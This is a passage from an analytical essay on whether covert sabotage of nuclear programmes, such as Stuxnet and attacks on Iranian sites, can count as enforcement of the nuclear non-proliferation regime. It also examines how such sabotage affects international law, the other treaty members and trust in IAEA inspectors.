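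Members don't all start from the same place, of course. Say that a friend of the accused state starts with 30% for an accident, 69% for a rival and 1% for enforcement, and a friend of the likely saboteur starts with 40%, 20% and 40%. This is how much each would believe in enforcement:

| Member | At the start | After the failure | If the council then says it ordered the act | If the council then stays silent |
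|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 10% | 24% | 91% | 12% |
| Friend of the accused | 1% | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| Friend of the likely saboteur | 40% | 70% | 99% | 48% |

Without a statement from the council, the saboteur's friends probably see the sabotage as enforcement of the treaty, while the accused state's friends see it as an ordinary attack. The broken machines give neither group much reason to change its mind. A statement from the council doesn't fully persuade the accused state's friends that the sabotage was a sanction, but it brings them much closer to that view.

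These percentages also somewhat overstate the case for treating the sabotage as a sanction, because they cover only the motive. A member that is 70% sure the saboteur meant to enforce the treaty has still learned nothing about whether the regime's deciding body authorized the act. It needs the council's statement or other evidence of a mandate to establish that.

### What silence does to the law

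Governments also look at one another's acts to see what customary law allows. When a state acts openly and gives its legal reasons, other states can agree, protest or propose a narrower rule.

In a 2015 article, Alexandra Perina, a lawyer at the US State Department, examined what happens to this process when a state acts and says nothing. Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* reprints the article's opening example. Somebody kills a person with ties to a terrorist group in East Africa. Some reports blame the United States, whose officials decline to comment, and others blame local rivals working for a different government. Nobody ever claims or justifies the strike. Other states can't tell whether they should object, or whether a government with an undisclosed legal theory might strike on their territory. The responsible state has to worry that others will cite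 the strike as a precedent.

*Black Holes and Open Secrets* (Anderson 2015) reproduces Perina's conclusions, which give some support to both critics and defenders of secrecy. Perina points out that covert acts aren't necessarily unlawful, since states also hide lawful acts for diplomatic and strategic reasons. But a state that hides an act it believes was lawful loses the chance to strengthen the rule it relied on and leaves the legal argument to third parties. If the act was unlawful, hiding it may damage the law less than committing it openly, because nobody can cite it as a precedent. But unacknowledged acts also make other states doubt whether anyone still treats the rule as binding, and a rule that enough states doubt can fall out of use.

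If the makers of Stuxnet thought that a state could lawfully wreck centrifuges to enforce the NPT, they never argued for it, so academics and journalists had to guess at their reasons. Roscini, for instance, had to assume that states were behind the operation before he could discuss whether it was lawful.

Governments have become somewhat more forthcoming since Perina wrote. According to *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, many of their published statements on cyber operations are good evidence of what they believe the law to be. But a member that reads a government's paper on countermeasures still doesn't know whether that government meant its theory to cover a particular unclaimed explosion.

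The other members said very little about Stuxnet, and in 2011 the American lawyer David Fidler suggested that their silence was a kind of acquiescence. In his view, states didn't seem to think the rules on force and armed attack applied, though they would probably have reacted differently to bombs. He also thought the leading cyber powers wanted to raise the threshold for what counts as force, to leave themselves more room to experiment.

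Roscini disagrees, partly because the silence wasn't complete. Iran called the attack "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the UN Charter. Its foreign minister avoided legal terms for the use of force at the United Nations in September 2012, but members of its UN mission cited the Charter's ban on force in a newspaper article the following February. Roscini's main objection, though, is that no state had admitted to Stuxnet or offered a legal justification for it, so the other states had no legal claim to accept.

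They had other reasons to keep quiet. Roscini mentions that many of Iran's neighbours weren't sorry to see its programme delayed, that there was little reliable information about the damage or who caused it, that some states ran similar operations or hoped to, and that attention was on the Arab uprisings. A state could keep quiet for any of these reasons without accepting a general rule that would allow similar sabotage of its own power stations.

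The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law support Roscini's approach. They say that a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice, but only if those states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, raises the difficulty that secrecy keeps states from being in a position to react to espionage. Other governments knew about Stuxnet after September 2010, so they were partly in a position to react, but they still didn't know which state's legal position they would be answering.

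A government that knows who carried out the sabotage may still prefer to say nothing. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how states conceal other states' covert interventions as well as their own to keep a conflict limited. A member that stays silent for this reason may strongly disapprove of the act.

### When the attacker admitted it

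On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor near Baghdad. Israel announced the raid and called it self-defence, saying the reactor was about to start working and would produce bombs for use against Israel. Because everybody knew who had done it and why, the other states could respond to the argument as well as to the damage.

Within days of Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the IAEA Board condemned it on 12 June 1981. The UN Security Council followed on 19 June with *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The resolution noted that Israel had never joined the NPT, while Iraq had joined and accepted inspections, which the IAEA said had worked satisfactorily so far. It also called the raid a serious threat to the whole system of safeguards on which the NPT rests. The Council's voting record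 shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour.

An attack meant to stop a state from getting the bomb can look to the other members like an attack on the regime. Horschig recalls that Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General at the time, said much the same. If a government can bomb a reactor that inspectors have approved, other states may wonder what they gain by letting inspectors in.

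The Council also relied on Israel's admission when it considered Iraq entitled to redress for the destruction, "responsibility for which has been acknowledged by Israel". It called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards. Israel neither paid compensation nor opened the facilities, and the United States helped to shield it from harsher measures, such as suspension from the IAEA. But because Israel had acknowledged the raid, the members could say on the record that it was not theirs, which they have never been able to say about Stuxnet.

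Israel's next raid on a reactor went very differently. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in Syria, which American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Within a month Israel confirmed that it had struck Syria but refused to say what it had hit, and it didn't officially acknowledge destroying the reactor until 2018. Syria at first denied any damage and cleared the site. Only a few governments protested, including Iran, Russia and North Korea. The Security Council never condemned the raid, even after American officials publicly described the target in April 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that the United States had withheld its information and that Israel had undermined verification.

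Israel's silence probably contributed to the difference, but the cases also differed in other ways. Iraq's reactor was under safeguards, while Syria had hidden its reactor from the inspectors. Iraq campaigned hard for condemnation, while Syria wanted people to stop asking about the site. Publicity doesn't guarantee a reaction. Between 1984 and 1988 Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr at least seven times, and the Council did not condemn these raids as it had condemned the one on Osirak. An acknowledgement gives members the chance to judge an attack, but some will decline if they have no interest in judging it.

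### The case for keeping quiet

Defenders of secrecy can accept most of this and still argue that covert pressure strengthens a treaty. Christopher Ford, an American nonproliferation specialist then out of government, made such an argument in a talk in late 2011. In *Nonproliferation and Covert War*, he stressed that he was not advocating a covert campaign, only suggesting that it might be less unlawful and less unwise than many people thought.

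Ford regarded Iran as a crisis for the whole nonproliferation regime, because other states could see that nobody was enforcing its rules. He suggested that sabotage could be worthwhile even after Iran had built a bomb, if it showed other governments the consequences of violating the NPT. They would then remember Iran as a state that got a weapon but then suffered decades of isolation, poverty and mysterious explosions. He compared this to the British navy's execution of Admiral John Byng in 1757, which Voltaire said was meant to encourage the others.

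This has some force, since sabotage can deter even when no state claims it. If the plants of treaty violators kept failing while everyone else's ran smoothly, governments would notice, and they might decide against a weapons programme without learning who was responsible.

Byng is an awkward example for Ford, though. A court-martial found the admiral guilty of failing to do his utmost against the French, and the navy shot him on the deck of a warship, so every other officer knew what he had done and who had punished him. If he had disappeared without explanation, they might have blamed a personal enemy. Ford also says that Stuxnet's designers apparently meant the breakdowns to go on indefinitely without the Iranians noticing an attack. If such sabotage works as planned, other states learn only that centrifuges are unreliable.

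No one can explain the lesson either. As Ford says, serving officials can only issue the denial one would expect from them whether or not it was true. In the terms of the worked example, a denial that is equally likely under every explanation doesn't change any of the probabilities. And if the aim is to make an example of Iran whether or not it complies, the saboteur can't legally excuse the sabotage as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must aim at compliance.

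A different defence is that exposing a violation sometimes weakens a regime. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue this in a study of declassified American records. Members who learn that cheating is more common than they had thought may feel less ashamed to cheat themselves, and a neighbour that feels threatened may start its own weapons programme. A government that wants to protect the regime should therefore keep a violation secret if exposure wouldn't stop the violator and others would probably follow. Otherwise, it should publicise the violation. The United States seems to have reasoned this way about Israel. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

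Secret sabotage could help a treaty regime by keeping a violation hidden. If a government finds a secret weapons plant and quietly wrecks it, the violator's neighbours never hear about the plant and never feel the need for one of their own. This may be the best argument for secrecy on the regime's behalf, but it applies only while the violation is secret, before the regime's board has publicly found a breach. Once the board has done so, as it did with Iran in 2005, the neighbours already know about the violation, even if the response is hidden. Without a public finding, sabotage can't be the regime's sanction, so it can't be a sanction and help the regime in this way at the same time.

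In Carnegie and Carson's model, members who know that a powerful government sometimes hides violations start to suspect violations they haven't heard about. Members who know that somebody secretly sabotages violators could likewise come to suspect that ordinary breakdowns are sabotage.

Carnegie and Carson also suggest a less drastic use of secrecy in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2017). They observe that states often want to reveal what they know about other states' violations but fear exposing their spies and methods. An international body that can keep secrets eases this problem, because a state can share its intelligence without making it public. A government that had found a hidden plant could then go to the inspection agency before considering sabotage. The agency would protect the source and still publish its finding.

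Michael Poznansky (2020) argues in *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention* that hiding a violation can be a way of respecting the rule. He studied US attempts to change governments in Latin America. By one count, the United States intervened militarily in the region at least 35 times between 1898 and the mid-1930s, usually without embarrassment. Then the UN Charter and the Organization of American States put the ban on intervention into treaties. During the Cold War, the United States pursued regime change in the region openly only three times, in the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama, and covertly 18 times.

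Poznansky attributes much of this shift to the treaties. In February 1960, when American officials were planning to remove Fidel Castro, the head of the navy wrote that the United States could seize Cuba by force, but that this would prove it unwilling to keep its treaties when they became inconvenient. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that admitting involvement meant admitting a violation of the UN Charter. So American officials chose a secret invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, even though secrecy made it less likely to succeed. Poznansky concludes that a hidden violation differs from a brazen one, because a government that hides what it did cares at least a little about how others will see it.

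The pattern has exceptions. A review of Poznansky's book in Responsible Statecraft (2021) points to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States carried out openly without the Council's authorisation. Poznansky's theory would have predicted a covert operation. The review adds that American governments have since mostly gone back to avoiding such open violations.

Poznansky's distinction is reassuring for the other members, because they can go on citing the ban on intervention and the saboteur can't easily say that the ban no longer applies. But the argument doesn't support the claim that sabotage is a sanction, and probably weakens it. On this account, the saboteur hides because it expects others to see a violation. A government that had a mandate, or thought it could persuade the members that it was enforcing their treaty, would have much less reason to hide.

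### Who gets sabotaged, and by whom

Whatever deference secrecy shows weakens as secret attacks become familiar. In *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Horschig (2024) counted 70 known operations against nuclear programmes from the early 1940s to 2023, including airstrikes, killings, sabotage and hacking. Fifteen date from the first years of the 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Seven came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period.

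Horschig worries about a cycle in which states that have lost faith in the regime attack, and their attacks reveal that loss of faith to everyone else. Since those responsible have faced few serious consequences, they and others may attack again. The regime's institutions oppose such attacks in principle but have largely ignored them in practice, so verification loses some of its legitimacy. Members also become less trusting and less open with one another. We would also expect this if Council approval is a focal point, as Voeten holds.

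The rise in recorded attacks doesn't prove that members think less of the IAEA than they used to. The count covers only known operations, so part of the rise may come from better detection and more reporting. It also mixes secret sabotage with open raids like the one on Osirak. Most importantly, it measures attacks, not members' opinions. Horschig's account of how attacks could weaken the regime is plausible and fits the trend, but the same trend could appear if the regime were weakening for other reasons and the attacks were a symptom.

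Other members can draw Ford's lesson from sabotage only if misfortune follows violation. But Horschig's list of targets includes South Korea's nuclear research institute, which hackers connected to North Korea attacked in 2021, and three American national laboratories, which a Russian group targeted in 2022. Neither case was a response to a breach of the NPT. A government that studied the whole record would probably conclude that states attack their enemies' nuclear programmes whether or not those enemies have violated the treaty.

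The timing also makes it hard for the other members to see such attacks as the consequence of a decision they took part in. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, when the inspectors were satisfied, and the IAEA Board first found Iraq in breach ten years later. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. Neither attack could have been a response to a finding that came years afterwards. That is true of the Syrian raid even though one can fairly credit Israel's intelligence service with having been right.

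The charge of selective enforcement is harder to rebut because the main suspect is Israel, which accounts for a considerable share of the attacks on Horschig's list and, most observers believe, has nuclear weapons. The NPT's non-nuclear members gave up the option of having such weapons. Israel kept that option by staying outside the treaty, yet it appears to decide which of them to punish. The United States, the other suspect in the Stuxnet case, agreed in 1969 to keep quiet about Israel's arsenal. Horschig notes a wider complaint that enforcement serves the states that already have nuclear weapons.

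When NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which several Arab governments treated as one of the conditions for the extension. In 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in Geneva to protest at the lack of progress towards that goal. The protest wasn't about sabotage, but a government that already thinks the rules favour Israel is unlikely to see an unexplained explosion in Iran as impartial justice.

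Selective enforcement is still enforcement. Speeding tickets are valid even if the police stop only some of the speeding drivers, and the Security Council could in principle give a mandate to a state outside the treaty. But a driver who suspects bias can take the ticket to court, ask how many others were stopped, and hear the officer's explanation. Members can't examine an unclaimed attack in this way, so those who suspect bias have no particular reason to stop suspecting it.

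### What the surveys can show

Some researchers have tested whether approval by an international body changes people's minds about military force. They describe a military operation to survey respondents, telling some at random that the Security Council approved it and others that it did not. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers comes from the approval and not from the respondents' politics. Experiments of this kind, including those of Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, generally find that Americans are more willing to support force when the Council has endorsed it.

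Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, ran online experiments that varied which country vetoed a resolution authorising an American military action. A veto by a country that always says no gives the public little information. When Britain or France, both allies of the United States, cast the veto, support fell, and respondents also saw the action as less legitimate, less legal and less in the American interest. The allied veto didn't change what they expected about cost, casualties or how long the fighting would last.

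People therefore seem to treat the Council's votes as information, much as the undecided member does in the worked example, and to give more weight to votes that surprise them. They might discount a Russian veto on Iran but take a French one seriously. Nobody votes on unclaimed sabotage, so the public gets no such information about it.

Secrecy itself may bother citizens less than one would expect. Rachel Myrick's experiments on American attitudes suggest that people judge a secret operation largely by whether it succeeded. If so, secrecy does not automatically reduce public support, and a government that covertly breaks centrifuges has little to fear from its own voters as long as the damage lasts.

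None of this establishes how governments judge sabotage. Most of the respondents were ordinary Americans thinking about their own country's operations, but the relevant audience is officials in Brasília, Cairo or Jakarta thinking about another country's. Those officials have intelligence reports, alliances and trade to consider, and they know that their votes may later be cited against them. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, point out that research had paid little attention to people who take part in making foreign policy, and ran an experiment on a sample that included American foreign policy elites. Such a sample is closer to the people who decide for governments, but these elites came from only one country and answered as individuals.

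Respondents in the experiments also read who is using force, against whom and with whose approval, and they know that the description is true. Deniable sabotage withholds that information. A closer test would give officials from many member states a report of an unexplained failure at a suspect plant, and vary whether the regime's council, a single state or nobody claims responsibility. It would then ask the officials how they would vote the next time the inspection agency's board had to decide whether a state was in breach.

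## How the accused state sees the regime and its inspectors afterwards

Unlike the other members, the accused state can examine the broken machines, but it often knows no more than they do about who broke them. If it sees the damage as a sanction, it has some reason to comply. If it sees the damage as a rival's attack, it will probably improve its defences and hit back. If it suspects that the inspectors helped the attacker, it has a reason to keep them out.

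Iraq and Iran both blamed hostile states for covert action against them and accused inspectors of helping those states. Neither ever publicly treated the action as the regime's penalty. Iraq's accusation against inspectors was partly true, but such accusations need some checking, because a government with something to hide has an obvious motive for calling its inspectors spies.

### Iraq and the inspectors on loan

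After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts, including the United States, which also wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were CIA agents. Time observed that newspaper reports in January 1999 strengthened that complaint.

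The US government soon confirmed part of the story. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages of the Iraqi security services. A *Washington Post* article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reported that the monitoring went on intermittently for nearly three years. Officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the search for weapons, according to Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999). This is plausible because the units that guarded Saddam Hussein also hid the weapons, so anyone listening for news of the weapons would have learned about his guards as well. For the same reason, the explanation can't have reassured Iraq much.

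Other allegations are less certain. In March 1999 the *Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment relaying pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes that this operation, unlike the confirmed one, would have been unrelated to banned weapons, and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, suggested that an inspection team with nine CIA officials might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996. The White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change the regime, and Ritter did not offer proof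 of every claim.

UNSCOM had already left Iraq when these reports appeared. It withdrew in December 1998, just before the American and British bombing, and Iraq refused to let it return. The reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible, instead of borrowing experts from governments. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, this decision reflected the allegations of bias and spying. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return, and its inspectors would work directly for the UN.

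Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, explained its new arrangements for handling intelligence in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. One specialist would receive the intelligence, and the government that supplied it would decide how much further it could be shared. Blix promised to throw out any inspector who also worked for another agency, and said the commission's mandate did not include finding out where Saddam Hussein was. But he conceded that inspectors might have to tell intelligence agencies what they were interested in, so even this arrangement would reveal some information. The Institute for Science and International Security thought a ban on sharing information with governments would be a mistake, because inspectors who found suspicious equipment routinely needed to ask the supplier's country about it.

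Even after the reforms, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, as Blix told the Council in January 2003 (speech reprinted by 1 Earth Media). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives good evidence that Iraq's fear of spying was real and not just an excuse. In captured recordings of private meetings, Saddam Hussein and senior officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites such as presidential palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected the president. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, so it was obstructing inspectors when it had little left to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, a mistake that contributed to the invasion of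 2003.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer instead emphasises that Iraq's leaders expected the sanctions to continue whether they revealed more or kept denying everything, and that they had trouble controlling their own officials. Both explanations can be true. But the recordings are better evidence of what the leaders feared than any speech at the UN, because the leaders had no foreign audience to impress when they were recorded.

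The UNSCOM affair involved spying, not sabotage, but it gave every state accused in later cases a documented example of a government using a treaty body's inspections for its own purposes.

### From bad engineering to "nuclear terrorism"

While Stuxnet was still hidden, Iran suspected its own engineers. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, write that perhaps more than 20% of the centrifuges at Natanz failed, compared with the up to 10% that engineers would normally expect. Iran dismissed some of its scientists. One participant in the operation later told the *New York Times* that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid".

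The paper includes a mathematical model of how this self-doubt could put pressure on a government. The numbers in the following example are invented, but the results follow from the paper's formula. Suppose that economic sanctions cost the government 30% of what a finished nuclear programme would be worth to it. It should give up if it thinks the programme has less than a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that secret sabotage makes the chance of success look half as high as it is. If the government thinks its enemy is only 10% likely to be capable of such sabotage, it mostly believes what it sees and abandons any programme whose true chance of success is below about 55%. If it thinks the likelihood is 90%, it blames most of the failures on the enemy and gives up only when the true chance of success is below about 32%.

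Stuxnet's exposure in 2010 moved Iran from the first situation towards the second. Vićić and colleagues note that Iran has since blamed sabotage for several apparent accidents. After the fire at Natanz in July 2020, Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, said that not everything that happens in Iran is necessarily related to Israel.

The same paper suggests that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, by making its nuclear programme look hopeless. The timing fits, but the Security Council was also tightening its sanctions in those years, and Iran went on installing centrifuges. Even if the paper is right, Iran was responding to open sanctions and a programme that seemed to be failing on its own, not to a second, secret sanction.

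By September 2012 Iran knew about Stuxnet and had lost several nuclear scientists to assassins. That month its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, called this "nuclear terrorism" and urged the Security Council to act, but did not name the states responsible. In the same speech, reported in Capital FM's *Iran demands UN action against killers of nuclear scientists* (2012), he told the Council to stop using fears of nuclear weapons as a pretext "to act as a legislative body". The United States denied any part in the killings, and Israel refused to comment.

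Salehi thus held the Council responsible for its sanctions and other states responsible for the sabotage. The speech was partly for show, since the United States could veto any Council action. But asking the Council to punish the sabotage would have been odd if Iran had thought the Council was behind it.

### The power lines to Fordow

Iran was more suspicious of the inspection agency. On 17 September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had survived a bomb attack in Tehran two years earlier, warned the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. According to Abbasi (2012), in *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi*, someone had used explosives on 17 August to cut the power lines to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant near Qom. Early the next morning, an IAEA inspector asked to make an unannounced inspection.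 Abbasi asked whether the two events were connected, and who else could have entered the plant so quickly to record the failures.

The speech gives no evidence, apart from the timing, that the explosion and the inspection were connected. Unannounced inspections are a normal part of the agency's work at enrichment plants, so one could easily follow an explosion by chance. If inspectors made two such visits a month at random, the chance of one falling on the day after a given explosion would be about one in fifteen. Over five acts of sabotage, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be nearly 30%. The agency's real schedule may have been different. Abbasi also mentioned an earlier attack on the power lines to Natanz but did not report that any inspector had arrived after it.

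Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, called the accusation "baseless". According to Naharnet's *IAEA Chief Rejects Iran's 'Terrorism' Charges*, he had kept quiet at first to avoid dignifying it with an answer. The Forward's *U.N. Warns Iran To Cooperate on Nukes* reports that the agency also told Abbasi it remained committed to dialogue. Both responses were reasonable, but neither could prove to a suspicious government that no inspector had passed on information.

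Abbasi also made a better argument, which doesn't depend on infiltration. The agency's reports after an attack give the number of centrifuges and the exact amount of enriched uranium, so attackers can use them to work out how much damage they did. Abbasi said that in May 2012 Iran had shown Amano a device with explosives hidden inside it and asked the agency to stop publishing such details, but that the next report was even more precise. Outside researchers have used the agency's centrifuge counts to estimate the damage from Stuxnet, and whoever launched the worm could have done the same. The agency can't easily withhold these figures, because other members need them to judge whether Iran is complying.

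The sabotage also gave Iran an argument for expanding its programme, though Iran may have wanted more centrifuges anyway. Abbasi told the conference that Iran had increased one group of centrifuges by half and started up others, partly "to deal with possible damages".

### Natanz and Karaj in 2021

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz while diplomats in Vienna were trying to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the attack was "reckless criminal nuclear terrorism" against a site under IAEA safeguards (Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). Iran's envoy in Vienna asked the IAEA to take action against those responsible, according to *Iran's Envoy*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim.

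Iranian officials were less consistent about who had done it. In the letter, Zarif withheld final judgement on the culprit while an investigation continued, according to Iran International's *Zarif Threatens 'Upward Leap' In Nuclear Activities*. But on social media he accused Israel of boasting about its efforts to stop the deal's restoration, in posts that The Iran Primer reproduces. Israel did not formally comment, but several Israeli news outlets quoted unnamed intelligence sources who credited Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with the attack and said it could set enrichment back by up to nine months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian FM calls cyberattack on Natanz a war crime, nuclear terrorism*.

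Zarif said Israel attacked Natanz because Iran was close to getting its economic sanctions lifted through an agreement. That motive would be almost the opposite of a sanction's, which is to punish a state for breaking an agreement. Nobody outside the operation knows whether he was right. But no one had publicly given Iran another motive, so it had little reason to think that returning to the deal's limits would stop the explosions.

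Two days after the blast, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% (AFP, *After Natanz blast, Iran vows to ramp up uranium enrichment*, 2021). The deal had limited enrichment to 3.67%, and weapons normally need about 90%. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision a response to Israel's "nuclear terrorism" (Oman Observer, *Iran says 60% enrichment response to Israel's 'nuclear terrorism'*, 2021). Zarif told Iranian lawmakers that Iran could now fill Natanz with more advanced centrifuges and that the attack would strengthen its position in the talks.

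The explosion probably affected the timing of this decision but doesn't fully explain it. Iran had been rebuilding its programme since the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*, and had raised enrichment to 20% in January 2021. A higher level of enrichment was also useful in the negotiations. Iran still gave inspectors access, and a timeline in The Iran Primer records that they visited Natanz three days after the explosion.

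The next attack led to a direct dispute over the IAEA's cameras. On 23 June 2021 somebody attacked a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. News reports described a small drone, and no government claimed responsibility. The IAEA had four cameras in the workshop. By September, inspectors had established that one was destroyed, with its memory unit missing, and another was badly damaged. That month Iran agreed to let inspectors service cameras at its nuclear sites but refused them access to Karaj. Iranian officials said they first had to find out whether the attackers had used the cameras.

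The agency categorically rejected the idea. In December its current head, Rafael Grossi, called it absurd and showed journalists a camera of the same kind. The cameras stored their recordings internally and did not transmit them. Under an arrangement of February 2021, the recordings stayed in Iran, and the agency could not view them unless Iran released them. It is hard to see how the agency could have passed on pictures it had never seen. Iran agreed to new cameras in December, on condition that its own security officials could examine one first. It then moved the work from Karaj to other sites, citing the attack.

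This was about as good an answer as the agency could have given, because Iran had made a claim about a specific device. But it didn't address the wider suspicion that someone had, over the years, learned the building's layout from an inspector.

### Why the agency can't clear itself

Coe and Vaynman's theory helps explain why that suspicion does so much harm. Inspections must be thorough enough to give a good chance of catching a cheat, but they must not reveal so much that the other side would do better attacking than keeping to the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

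Suppose Iran's opponents insist on at least an 80% chance of detecting a secret enrichment plant, and Iran feels safe with inspections that give up to a 90% chance. Both sides can accept any level between 80% and 90%. Then somebody wrecks a plant, apparently with inside knowledge. Iran decides that detailed inspections would help the next saboteur, and now feels safe only up to 70%. No level is acceptable to both sides any more, even if Iran has no greater wish to cheat than before. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger from inspections is real and both sides know how large it is, but a false suspicion would affect Iran's decision in the same way.

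An independent agency can in principle solve the problem by inspecting everything and telling the members only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the agency. UNMOVIC tried to earn that trust through its rules on intelligence, and the IAEA's safeguards agreements likewise require it to keep confidential what states tell it.

Unclaimed sabotage damages this trust in a way an innocent agency can't repair. The agency can question its staff and check its computers, but finding no leak doesn't prove there wasn't one. The attacker knows where the information came from, but can't say so without admitting to the attack.

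In the Stuxnet case, the attackers had several possible sources of information besides inspectors. Iran's government published photographs in 2008 that showed control screens at Natanz, and journalists reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who supplied information about the plant. The attackers may not have needed an inspector's help, but it's still possible that they had it.

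An attacker that admitted the sabotage could at least say that the inspectors had no part in it. This would give the agency only limited help, because the accused state might not believe it and the attacker would probably still refuse to name its real sources. But if the regime itself claimed the sabotage, the accused state would have more reason than before to suspect the inspectors, who work for the same regime.

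### What changed when the attackers were known

The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and from February 2026 were open acts of war by Israel and the United States. They give some idea of how much it matters whether the accused state knows who attacked it.

The strikes did far more harm to inspections than any known sabotage. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, and Iranian officials accused Grossi of helping to bring about the attack with critical reports. In September Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement after the UN sanctions returned and the Board passed another critical resolution.

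In November 2026 the agency told its members that Iran still refused to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Inspectors have had no access to the damaged sites since June 2025, although they inspected the Bushehr power station in September, according to the confidential report described in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They haven't been able to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they would normally check every month. That could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the 2025 bombing began.

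Iran still expressed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when legal and practical conditions allow. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to make sure nobody disclosed or exploited the information it held. So Iran still worries about leaks from the inspectors, the problem Abbasi described in 2012, even when its attackers act openly.

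Open attacks make it clearer what would have to change. Iran has said it wants the American threats to end, and the American president could in principle promise to end them. But a government that denies sabotaging Natanz can't credibly promise to stop.

Iran officially blames the attackers for the lost inspections. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Some Iranians want to go further and leave the NPT, which Article X allows on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered a country's supreme interests. Calls to leave have also come from the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses Iran's supreme leader, according to Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026).

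The broadcaster has an interest in exaggerating the threat, but outside commentators also take it seriously. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Iran as at a crossroads, and a commentator in Dawn argues that other states may conclude that only nuclear weapons would protect them. Iran stayed in the treaty through Stuxnet, the killings of its scientists and the explosions of 2020 and 2021. Two rounds of open war came between those events and the present debate, so it would be unfair to blame the debate mainly on sabotage.

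### Would Iran have restricted access anyway?

Critics of Iran have a simpler explanation for its disputes with the inspectors, which is that it had things to hide. At the conference where Abbasi spoke, the American delegate accused Iran of a "decade-long pattern of evasion", according to the IAEA's record of the meeting. The European Union complained that Iran had gone back on reporting duties it had freely accepted. If this explanation is right, Iran should have restricted inspections even when there had been no recent sabotage. The main restrictions before the 2025 war give a rough test:

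| Date | What Iran did | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access | The Board's vote to report Iran to the Security Council |
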